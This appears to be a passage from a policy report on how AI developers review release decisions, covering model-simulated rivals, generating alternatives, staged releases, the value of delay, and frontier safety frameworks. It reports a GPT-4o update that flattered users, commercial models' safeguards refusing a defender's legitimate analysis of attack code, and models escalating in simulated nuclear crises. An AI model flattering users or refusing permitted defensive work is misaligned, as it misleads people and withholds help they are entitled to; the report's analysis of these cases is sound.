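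Researchers can measure how often players make a given choice in a game by fixing the rules and running it with many people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each participant represented a company and was matched with an anonymous competitor. The game lasted ten rounds on average, and both players could develop their technology safely or unsafely. Whoever had taken more development steps by the end won the race. The main finding was that falling behind drives unsafe development.

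This finding suggests that, in the example of the rival who skips tests, a release is more dangerous if it leaves the rival clearly behind than if the rival already has something similar. But the participants were strangers who played a few rounds under rules set for them. A real company has customers, regulators and employees who may object to unsafe work, and it has more options than a choice between safe and unsafe.

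### Language models as stand-ins

A developer that cannot recruit 1,000 people might have language models play the roles instead, and could afford to repeat the simulation thousands of times. Repetition only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves, and people may behave differently.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved simultaneously, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack.

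None of the models chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. They responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. If a model with the same tendencies played a rival or a government in a simulated release, it might make that actor look less willing to compromise than it really is. Anthropic, for example, settled its dispute with the US government within weeks by adding a filter and promising earlier access to its models.

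No people played Payne's games, so the results do not directly measure how much models' behaviour differs from people's. Payne summarises an experiment that did compare them, in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a crisis between the US and China to language models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models also did not meaningfully account for differences between opponents. These were older models, but Payne's results give little reason to think that models have stopped tending to escalate.

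The choice of model can also change the forecast. In earlier work by Payne and a colleague, models made nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or exploit the other. Google's Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models were highly cooperative, and Claude was more flexible. A developer could therefore get a more cooperative simulated rival by switching to another company's model.

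Small changes to the scenario had large effects as well. In the nuclear games against other models, Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Each model played only 12 games against the others, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the reversal suggests that including a launch date could change the result of a simulated release. Reviewers should vary the wording and the model, and distrust any result that depends on one combination of the two.

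Some exercises use a model as the referee rather than as a player. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), the founder of a wargaming consultancy applied traditional refereeing practices to AI judges. The moves came from fixed scripts and no people took part, so the study bears on how a referee treats a given move, but it cannot establish what real players would have done.

Models could also stand in for users in a survey. Before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, OpenAI could have asked a model to answer as each of 1,000 different users. But the simulated users might differ too little from one another. The protest came from people with an unusually strong attachment to GPT-4o, and a model that produces 1,000 variations on a typical customer would miss them. Lamparth and colleagues found too little variation between simulated opponents in a military crisis, so the worry is reasonable, but their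 finding does not show that the same problem occurs in surveys. A developer can check by giving the same questions to a small sample of real users and comparing the spread of answers as well as the average.

A model can instead give a probability directly, without role-playing. It should then have a measured record on earlier questions, as OpenAI required of its human forecasters. That record has to come from questions whose outcomes were still unknown when the model answered, preferably about how companies and governments respond to each other. A model that predicts elections or share prices well may still be poor at predicting what an official will do after an angry telephone call.

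Rival developers might also consult the same model. OpenAI warned in the GPT-4 report that if several banks relied on GPT-4 to think about economic risks, their decisions could become correlated and create new risks for the whole system. The same could happen among AI companies. If a widely used model predicts that competitors will launch sooner than they actually plan to, several companies may bring their own launches forward, making the forecast appear correct.

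## How can a review bring out alternatives nobody proposed?

However carefully a board compares options, it can only choose one that someone has designed. Often it has a single proposal to accept or reject. A forecast of how rivals or governments will react is then of little use, because the developer has no other plan to switch to. Alexander's *The Design of Alternatives in Organizational Contexts* describes designing options as a neglected stage of decision-making.

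### Nutt's studies of decisions

The management researcher Paul Nutt spent two decades collecting decisions and tracking their outcomes. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) covers 356 decisions by managers in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada, on matters such as new products, equipment and mergers. For each decision, Nutt separately asked the person responsible and one other participant what steps they had taken, and kept the case only if their accounts could be reconciled. He then checked whether the organisation was still using the result two years later.

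Managers considered several options in fewer than 20% of the decisions. When they did, 70% of decisions succeeded, compared with 56% when they didn't.

Davies, summarising the popular book *Decisive* by Chip and Dan Heath, attributes other, more widely circulated figures to Nutt's 1993 study of 168 decisions. In this account, only 29% of teams considered more than one alternative, and "whether or not" decisions failed 52% of the time, compared with 32% for other decisions. The abstract of that study, *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making*, reports more generally that managers often imposed a ready-made solution and that this seldom worked.

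Nutt's main measure of success was whether the organisation carried out a decision and kept using the result. A merger counted as a success if the companies completed it. By that standard, a harmful AI release would be a success if the developer kept it on the market for two years. Nutt found that decisions that stayed in use also tended to be rated as more valuable, but the ratings came from people involved in the decisions.

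The figures also don't prove that adding an option causes success, because Nutt observed managers without assigning some of them to look for more options. Managers with more time, or with colleagues who trust them, may find it easier both to explore alternatives and to carry out whatever they choose. Managers who consider only their own idea may also be more likely to impose it by edict, and only 35% of decisions imposed that way were in full use after two years.

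The decisions may also differ in difficulty. *How decision makers evaluate alternatives and the influence of complexity* (Nutt, 1998) used the number of alternatives as one measure of a decision's complexity. If people look for more options when a decision is hard, the simple comparison could even understate the benefit of having them. An experiment that required randomly chosen teams to develop a second option would help settle the question.

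Chip Heath goes further than this evidence allows. In *Making great decisions* (2015), he says decisions "improve dramatically" with a second alternative. He cites a technology firm whose leaders assessed decisions they had made ten years earlier. The share that had turned out really well was six times higher when the team had considered two alternatives. But the leaders were judging their own decisions, and the same objections about time, trust and difficulty apply.

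### Starting from the aim

In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney recommends stating objectives first and using them to create alternatives. He thinks people usually work in the wrong order, listing the available alternatives before asking what they want from them. For example, people who draw up air pollution standards usually focus on the concentration of each pollutant. If they asked those affected what they cared about, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs, and could design standards with these in mind.

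In the hypothetical case, the developer wants software makers to fix the worst flaws before attackers have a similar tool. Reviewers who start from this aim might suggest that the developer itself search the most important software for flaws, or pay engineers to help small software makers with repairs. Neither idea requires releasing the model. If the developer also wants revenue, it could sell customers reports on their own software instead of access to the model.

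People seem to miss good options unless they are prompted to look for them. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of important personal decisions. When the options were not obvious, participants identified fewer than half of them, and the ones they missed were on average as good as the ones they found. Prompting participants with their objectives increased both the number and the quality of the alternatives. They were deciding about their own lives, so the benefit to a company's board might be larger or smaller.

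In an experiment described in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management*, Selart and Johansen asked 65 human resources employees at a large Swedish organisation how it could save 20,000 Swedish crowns over a year. Employees who received a set of objectives produced about 12 ideas each, compared with 17 for those who went straight to solutions. But the researchers, who didn't know which group each idea came from, rated the ideas from the group with objectives as more innovative, at 4.38 out of 5 against 3.42.

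Innovative ideas are not always useful. The published examples from the objectives group include raising the quality of leadership and expanding health programmes for staff, which might cost far more than 20,000 crowns before they saved anything. The researchers also gave the employees their objectives, whereas in an earlier experiment by León, people who wrote their own produced more alternatives and more varied ones. Reviewers should therefore write the objectives themselves and check each new idea against the original aim.

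### Taking away the favourite

A quicker method is to rule out the favoured option and ask what the team would do instead. Heath calls this the vanishing options test. Krakovsky (2013) gives the example of a manager wondering whether to fire an underperforming employee. If firing were impossible, the manager might move the person to a more suitable job or find them a mentor.

In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Heath says that about 80% of the time, people think of something much better within three minutes, even after agonising over a decision for weeks. He cites no study for this figure, and an idea that looks much better after three minutes may look worse after a week. But a chance of finding a better option is worth three minutes of a review.

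OpenAI could have used the test before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, which it did to spare people a confusing choice. If its managers had been forbidden to remove the older model, they might have made automatic selection the default and moved GPT-4o to a settings page. The test works even when the team has never agreed on its objectives, because everyone knows which option has been ruled out. But the team may propose a slight variation on the favourite, such as a 65-day head start instead of 60, so the leader has to forbid similar options as well.

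### What environmental law requires

For more than 50 years, US law has required federal agencies to compare alternatives. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), an agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal, according to the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It must also analyse any negative environmental effects of taking no action.

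Agencies have used "no action" in two senses. For a new project, such as a dam, it means not building it. For land that an agency already manages, it means continuing the present plan, since a forest with no management at all would be a useless comparison. Reviewers of AI decisions need the same distinction. No action means keeping the model unreleased when the proposal is to release it, and letting people continue to use it when the proposal is to withdraw it.

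Taking no action deserves as much scrutiny as the proposal. Keeney (2021) warns that people have a strong bias towards the status quo when they consider an important change to a business. They may therefore overlook harm that would continue or get worse if nothing changed.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) still requires agencies to compare alternatives, but the rules around that comparison have become looser. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalised the repeal of regulations that had applied across the government. The Department of the Interior has moved most of its procedures into a handbook, which it can change more quickly than a regulation. According to Harvard EELP's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements*, the new agency procedures generally limit which effects agencies must analyse, reduce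 opportunities for public comment and bar new research to complete a review. Agencies may therefore have less evidence about the alternatives they compare.

Harvard EELP reports many cases in which information about alternatives or a project's design affected an agency's decision, even though NEPA does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option. These cases show that the requirement to consider alternatives can affect decisions, but not how often it does.

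### Straw options

Critics have long complained that agencies compare the project they want with options they would never choose. *Improving alternatives for environmental impact assessment* (Steinemann, 2001) argues that the alternatives often reflect an agency's agenda and its preference for the proposed action. Agencies can overlook or informally drop environmentally better options before formal analysis begins, and the public is often consulted too late to influence the design.

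The Forest Service once reviewed which undeveloped areas to protect as wilderness. The Environmental Law Reporter (1980) published the complaint that all but one of the many alternatives the service had examined were heavily skewed towards development, which left little real choice.

The stated purpose of a decision can also rule out alternatives. *Federal Environmental Impact Statements* reports that agencies and courts agree an agency need not evaluate an alternative that fails to meet the declared purpose and need. An agency that declares a need for a larger airport does not have to consider better trains. Similarly, if a developer's stated aim is "to release the model this autumn", that aim rules out both limited access and a longer delay before anyone has examined them.

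Judges have cited the Eighth Circuit's *Env't Def. Fund, Inc. v. Corps of Engineers* (1972) for the rule that agencies must evaluate their projects objectively, but that individual officials need not be impartial. This seems realistic, since people seldom propose a plan they don't favour. But it makes letting them write the alternatives risky. Norway has outsiders review the options for its largest public projects.

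A company can guard against straw options, which are included only to make the preferred option look better, by giving each alternative to someone who has time to improve it before the comparison. Reviewers can also ask the decision-maker to name circumstances in which they would choose each alternative. If there are none, that alternative is a straw option.

### Alternatives to a general release

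A developer that is considering a general release usually has at least six alternatives:

- It can delay the release. This helps if something useful will happen in the meantime, such as repairs or further tests, and the value of waiting depends on what that is.
- It can limit access to certain users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. Someone then has to choose the users and check what they do.
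- Releasing a smaller model, or one without a particular ability, reduces the capability available to everyone, including people with good uses for it.
- Stronger safeguards keep the capability but block more requests, including harmless ones, as Anthropic's extra filter for Claude Fable 5 did.
- Warning those affected gives them time to prepare, although it may also alert rivals and attackers.
- The developer can decide against release. It may still use the model internally, for example to find flaws and report them.

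These options can be combined. The hypothetical plan already includes a delay, limited access and safeguards, but its authors settled on all three before comparing them with anything else.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model that wrote fluent text, is an early example of choosing something between full release and none. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news, spam or impersonations, so in February it published only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in November. Meanwhile, it gave outside researchers access to larger versions to study misuse and ways of detecting the model's output.

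Releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI evidence it would not otherwise have had before the full release. In surveys by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the May version's text at 6.07 out of 10, the August version's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. The full model's text therefore appeared only slightly more convincing than the August version's. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

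Many researchers objected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and that outsiders could not check its claims about a model they did not have. Then in August, two graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model. After that, withholding the original would have prevented less misuse, because anyone could download a similar model even if OpenAI never released its own.

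The absence of serious misuse does not show that the staged release worked, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI's better argument was that it could not know in February how dangerous the model was, and that it could stop after any stage. However, it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, restricting who could use the model instead of how large it was. Two months later, it offered Claude Fable 5 to the public.

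The restriction let defenders use the model while the general public could not. The announcement also prompted security staff elsewhere to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Because users reached the model through Anthropic's service, the company could revoke access, as it reportedly did with the South Korean telecommunications company. OpenAI could not have revoked access to GPT-2 for someone who had already downloaded it.

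To judge how much the defenders gained, reviewers would need to know how many serious flaws software makers fixed before a comparable model became public. A count of flaws found would not be enough, because attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is fixed.

The strongest recorded objections came from the US government, where some officials thought that the organisations Anthropic had added to the approved list made access too wide. Defenders outside the list could object that access was too narrow, since they faced the same attackers without the same help. Anthropic could hardly satisfy both groups, and any choice it made meant that a private company was deciding who would be protected first. Limited access also makes a developer's claims harder to check, as critics had said of GPT-2.

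That dispute added to officials' distrust before the June shutdown. A developer considering limited access should therefore ask who will object to its access list, and agree beforehand on how to add to it.

### Four options for the hypothetical release

The table below compares the 60-day plan and three other options with the no-action alternative. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose widely used software contains 1,000 serious flaws that the model can find, and its makers can fix five a day once they know about them. If the developer does nothing, a rival will release a comparable model on day 180. To be cautious, suppose attackers get past the safeguards of any public model on the day it comes out.

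A flaw-day is one unrepaired flaw exposed to attackers for one day. If *r* flaws remain when attackers get the tool, makers need *r*/5 days to fix them, and on average half of them are open during that time:

*exposure = r/2 × r/5 = r²/10 flaw-days*

The 50 firms report enough flaws to keep the makers fully occupied. The developer's own staff are fewer and report only three a day.

| Option | Attackers get a comparable tool | Flaws unrepaired by then | Exposure in flaw-days | Change from no action | Main drawback |
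|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Day 180 | 1,000 | 100,000 | – | Nobody prepares for the rival's release |
| Release to everyone at once | Day 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | None | The attacks come six months sooner |
| Give 50 firms access, then release on day 60 | Day 60 | 700 | 49,000 | −51,000 | The date ignores the pace of repairs |
| Give 50 firms access, then release once 800 flaws are fixed | Day 160 | 200 | 4,000 | −96,000 | Slow makers can hold up the release |
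| Keep the model private and report flaws to makers | Day 180 | 460 | 21,160 | −78,840 | The developer pays for the work and sells no access |

The original plan is much better than no action, so a board that considered only whether to approve it would probably say yes. Two options that had not been proposed are better still. Even the private search beats the 60-day plan if the developer's staff report more than about 1.7 flaws a day.

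Which of those two options is better depends on how the rival reacts. Suppose news of the 50-firm trial might provoke it to launch on day 30, when 850 flaws would still be open and the exposure would be 72,250 flaw-days. If the chance of this is *p*, the expected exposure from releasing after 800 repairs is 4,000 + 68,250*p*. This exceeds the private search's 21,160 once *p* is above about 25%, assuming the developer can keep that search quiet.

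The table covers only exposure to attack. Before choosing, reviewers would also have to account for revenue, the benefits to ordinary users and the chance that one of the 50 firms leaks access, and replace the invented repair rate with figures from the software makers.

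## When is a review worth the delay?

Working out a better plan for the flaw-finding model takes time. Meanwhile customers go without the model, revenue arrives later and a rival may launch first. A review pays if the losses it prevents, on average, exceed what it costs:

*chance of serious failure × chance the review catches it × loss avoided > cost of delay + cost of false alarms*

Suppose a serious failure would do 1,000 units of harm, a review would catch 40% of such failures in time, and the delay would do 10 units of harm. The review's objections would also stop or change 10% of sound plans, and each of these false alarms would do 20 units of harm.

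| Chance of serious failure | Loss prevented | Cost of delay | Cost of false alarms | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 3% | 12 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 8 | 10 | 2.0 | −4.0 |

The review breaks even when the chance of failure is just under 3%.

A review catches a failure only if reviewers notice the fault and somebody acts on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluation has value only through repairs that depend on it. In the deployment it describes, findings arrived every fortnight, but the live system changed only three times in five months. The engineers may have had no time for repairs, or they may have saved up changes and made them together. If people acted on only half of the reviewers' findings in the example above, the review would in effect catch 20% of failures, and the break-even point would double to about 6%.

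### Which inputs can anyone estimate?

The cost of delay to the developer is the easiest part of the decision to estimate, because the developer has sales forecasts and knows what its staff cost. It will know less about what users lose by waiting.

Detection and false alarms are harder to measure because nobody learns whether a plan that reviewers stopped would have failed. An organisation could plant known faults in sample plans and count how many its reviewers find. The result would probably overstate their ability to find real faults, since people can only plant faults they have already thought of.

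To estimate the chance of failure, reviewers need a list of comparable releases, including those where nothing went wrong. This report covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and Grok's editing button because something went wrong with each, so reviewers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

The size of the loss is the hardest input to estimate, and informed people may differ about it by a factor of ten or more. The review breaks even at a 0.3% chance of failure if the loss is 10,000, and at 29% if the loss is 100. Reviewers can still use the calculation by working out the break-even point and asking whether the real chance is plausibly above it. Reviewers who disagree about whether a release has a 4% or a 6% chance of failing badly may well agree that the chance is above 0.3%.

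### Decisions that cannot be undone

A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights, such as those of GPT-2. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in work published the same year, explained why irreversible decisions deserve more patience. A government that preserves a wilderness can still develop it later, but it cannot restore a wilderness it has developed. Preservation therefore has extra value when the government may later learn how much the land is worth undisturbed. This holds even if the government is not averse to risk.

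Economists use the term "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of proving harmful. If the developer has published the weights, the harm is 600. If the developer hosts the model instead, it can limit the harm to 60 by withdrawing the model. Waiting three months means a loss of 10. In the middle column below, tests during that time show for certain whether the model is harmful.

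| Form of release | Release now | Wait and learn | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| Hosted model | 84 | 80 | 74 |

The developer should wait for the test results before publishing the weights, even though releasing them now has a positive expected value. It should release the hosted model now, because having to withdraw a bad model is a smaller loss than delaying a good one. If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting is a mistake in both cases.

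*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that this option value cannot exceed the information's value to the decision as a whole. In the example, perfect tests would prevent an expected loss of 60, so they would never be worth giving up more than 60. Some of the paper's conclusions change when the choice is not all or nothing, as in a staged release. But a developer that says it is waiting should at least be able to name what it expects to find out.

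In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model it had planned to launch the following week. Altman wrote that the company needed more safety tests and that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out (Gizmodo, 2025). The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned (Goldman, 2025). A delay that short is worthwhile if the tests had a real chance of stopping or changing the release, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

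*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can adopt an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. In the model, a firm that waits learns how the technology develops but nothing about how it would work in its own organisation. A benefits agency that waits a year will know more about language models, but not whether its caseworkers would stop reading claims closely, which it could learn from a small pilot.

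Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. If attackers break into a hospital while its defenders are waiting for a tool that would have found the flaw, releasing the tool afterwards won't undo the damage.

### When any developer can release

Several developers may have similar models, and if one publishes its weights, the restraint of the others achieves much less. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse this problem. Suppose each of five developers could release a model that would do more harm than good. Each judges independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the release is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is:

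*1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%*

With ten developers it would be 65%. This can happen without anyone being selfish or reckless, because the most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone. Open-weight models fit this description closely. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that each developer decides whether to release one solely on its own judgment, with no shared standards.

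Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, and they describe several ways to do it:

- The developers can share their evidence and reasoning. This may not produce agreement, and the evidence may itself be dangerous to share.
- Each can allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic. In one version of the model, a developer that is one of four should proceed only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds one standard deviation of its likely error. Few real decisions come with numbers that precise.
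- They can defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote, whatever they privately believe. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year could agree on guidelines.

With the figures above, a majority of the five would wrongly approve the release only 0.9% of the time. But this figure and the 41% both assume that the developers' errors are independent. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of a wrong release would be 10% with or without a vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. The average correlation among three language models answering 568 questions was 0.77. Developers that relied on such models to review their releases would therefore gain much less from voting.

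A vote also requires deciding who takes part. Limiting it to those able to release the model excludes anyone who thought such a model too dangerous to build, along with nearly everyone the release would affect.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument, that many people who acted against the views of their peers did a great deal of good. One was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction.

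*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues against adding a general rule against acting alone, because people already face strong pressure to conform. It recommends arguing about the specific harm instead. This is good advice when the harm is well understood, but a developer with a new kind of model may not know what the harm would be.

Readers who commented on that essay questioned the assumption that everyone acts for the common good. AI developers also want revenue, so one might release a model it knew to be harmful on balance, and better judgment would not prevent that.

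In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He worries most about rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he thinks future AI involves all three. On this view, a developer needs to be more cautious when nobody downstream can stop its mistake.

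If any of five reviewers can block a release, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good one, they will block 41% of good releases. An organisation that gives every reviewer a veto has to be able to tolerate having good releases blocked this often.

### The case against review

Opponents of delay argue that it does more harm than cautious people assume. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter whose signatories include Meta and Nvidia, concedes that modified copies of published weights are difficult to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and repair faults in an open model. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

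In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face finished the work with an open-weight model on its own machines. Nobody has measured how often this happens to defenders, so the harm is hard to estimate.

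Anthropic's Dario Amodei disputes that openness generally favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years at best. He wants such questions settled by rigorous tests before release, so the disagreement is a reason to review the most dangerous capabilities.

A review avoids less loss if rivals release similar models without waiting. Suppose there is a 70% chance that, whatever the developer does, a rival will soon release a model that causes the same loss. The loss avoided in the opening example then falls from 1,000 to 300, and the break-even chance of failure rises from 3% to about 10%. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which defends open models, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability at all or just leads some people to get it elsewhere.

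Commey cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that, in July 2026, leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. A developer that withholds a model with such abilities may therefore gain months, but probably not years.

Whether those months help depends on who has access to the AI model during them. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model of software defence and found that defenders do best when they receive a new AI model before attackers do. Defenders get no head start if both sides receive it at once or if neither does. The researchers took their capability figures from a panel of language models, so the ranking of these options is more reliable than any exact length of delay.

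Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender has protection in place before attackers get a comparable model and before the public release:

*μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)*

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 and 0.95 a year, so defenders take about five months on average and attackers just over a year. At those rates, the 60-day head start in the hypothetical case would succeed about 31% of the time, and a 160-day head start about 56% of the time. Extra time hardly helps if defenders are slow and attackers are fast. If μ were 0.5 and λ were 4, even an unlimited head start would succeed only one time in nine.

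Critics also suspect that companies use safety reviews as a pretext. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and others see a danger of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety protect the largest companies from competitors. Commey agrees that a developer can profit from restriction even if nobody is safer, because the developer keeps its subscribers and their data. But he notes that a developer can also profit from releasing too freely when the harm from misuse falls on other people. A commercial motive therefore doesn't show which side is right.

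An organisation can make it harder to use a review as a pretext for delay by writing down beforehand what question the review has to answer, when it will end and which findings would lead to approval. A fixed time limit, such as the 30-day window for US government review, also limits the harm delay can do.

### Choosing the depth of review

A developer can also choose a brief check, such as a one- or two-hour premortem, instead of a full review with an assumption register, forecasts and a search for alternatives. Suppose the brief check costs 1, catches 15% of serious failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound plans. The other figures are the same as in the opening example.

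| Chance of serious failure | Gain from a brief check | Gain from a full review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.5 | −8.0 | None |
| 2% | 1.0 | −4.0 | Brief check |
| 3.5% | 3.3 | 2.1 | Brief check |
| 5% | 5.6 | 8.1 | Full review |

At a 3.5% chance of failure, the full review is worth more than it costs, but the brief check is still better. The full review costs about 10 more than the brief check and catches an extra 25% of failures, so it is the better choice only when the chance of failure multiplied by the loss exceeds 10/0.25, or 40. For a loss of 1,000, the chance must be above 4%. The brief check is worth doing once the chance multiplied by the loss exceeds about 13.

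Most organisations won't have these numbers, so the following rule uses questions they can answer. It follows from the arguments above, but nobody has tested it.

| Situation | Depth of review |
|---|---|
| No finding could change the decision | None |
| The organisation would notice a failure quickly and could cheaply reverse its effects | None for a routine change, otherwise a brief check |
| The effects would be serious and lasting, but a longer review would produce no useful evidence | Brief check, then decide |
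| The effects would be serious and lasting, and a longer review could produce evidence that changes the decision | Full review |
| Others could have taken the same irreversible action and chose not to | Full review, including an attempt to learn their reasons |

If more than one row of the table applies, the organisation should use the lowest one, unless nothing could change the decision, in which case no review is worth holding. A brief check can also lead to a full review if someone raises a lasting harm that the plan does not address.

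The rule is based on effects because an organisation can often reverse an action without reversing its effects on people. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, so a brief check before removing the model might have been enough. X could switch off Grok's editing of real people just as easily, but it could not undo the humiliation of those whose pictures had already spread. That feature needed a full review, as does any plan to publish the weights of a model with new and dangerous abilities.

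*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a related rule for open-weight models, in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release each one. A developer could use both rules, first to decide how much to investigate and then how much to release.

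## How do AI developers review their own release decisions?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a procedure for deciding whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. These frontier safety frameworks list the dangerous capabilities to test for, the safeguards each capability requires, and who judges whether those safeguards are good enough. The companies write these rules themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains that even California's law on frontier models relies on developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them.

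### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a capability High if it could make an existing route to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open an entirely new one. Staff report on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reads the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects it, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on its legal duties, adds sections on reporting, outside experts and who is responsible for what.

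Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, relies on risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic describes its models' dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, then judges the remaining risk. Anthropic publishes the reports with some passages removed, and outsiders review some of them. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the release decision.

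Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. A model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case, which an internal body must find adequate before general release.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Research and safety staff | Staff, in a risk report | Staff, in test results and a safety case |
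| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | The staff who write and check the report | Internal safety specialists |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board, which has a safety committee | The board, under its general powers | Google's senior management, under its general powers |
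| What outsiders see | System cards and results of some outside tests | Published risk reports, some with an outside review | Published model reports |
| Must reviewers forecast others' reactions? | No, though a rival's release can justify weaker safeguards | No section covers it, though rivals' progress affects promises to delay | No |
| Must reviewers compare alternatives? | Only if safeguards fall short, when the advisory group can suggest other conditions for release | No section covers it | No, the test is whether the safety case is adequate |

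*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework's April 2026 update, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind involves external parties "where required or appropriate", so the choice is largely its own. Much the same criticism applies to the other two companies, although an outside reviewer of an Anthropic risk report can at least dispute the report's reasoning.

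The last two rows of the table show how far the frameworks fall short of a decision review. The frameworks concern severe harm from a model's capabilities, so a release can pass even if it is likely to provoke a government or alienate customers. Managers almost certainly discuss rivals and customers when they choose a launch date, but the frameworks do not require them to or assign anyone to check their conclusions.

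### The sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's framework did not cover this kind of fault. The company explained how it happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

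Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

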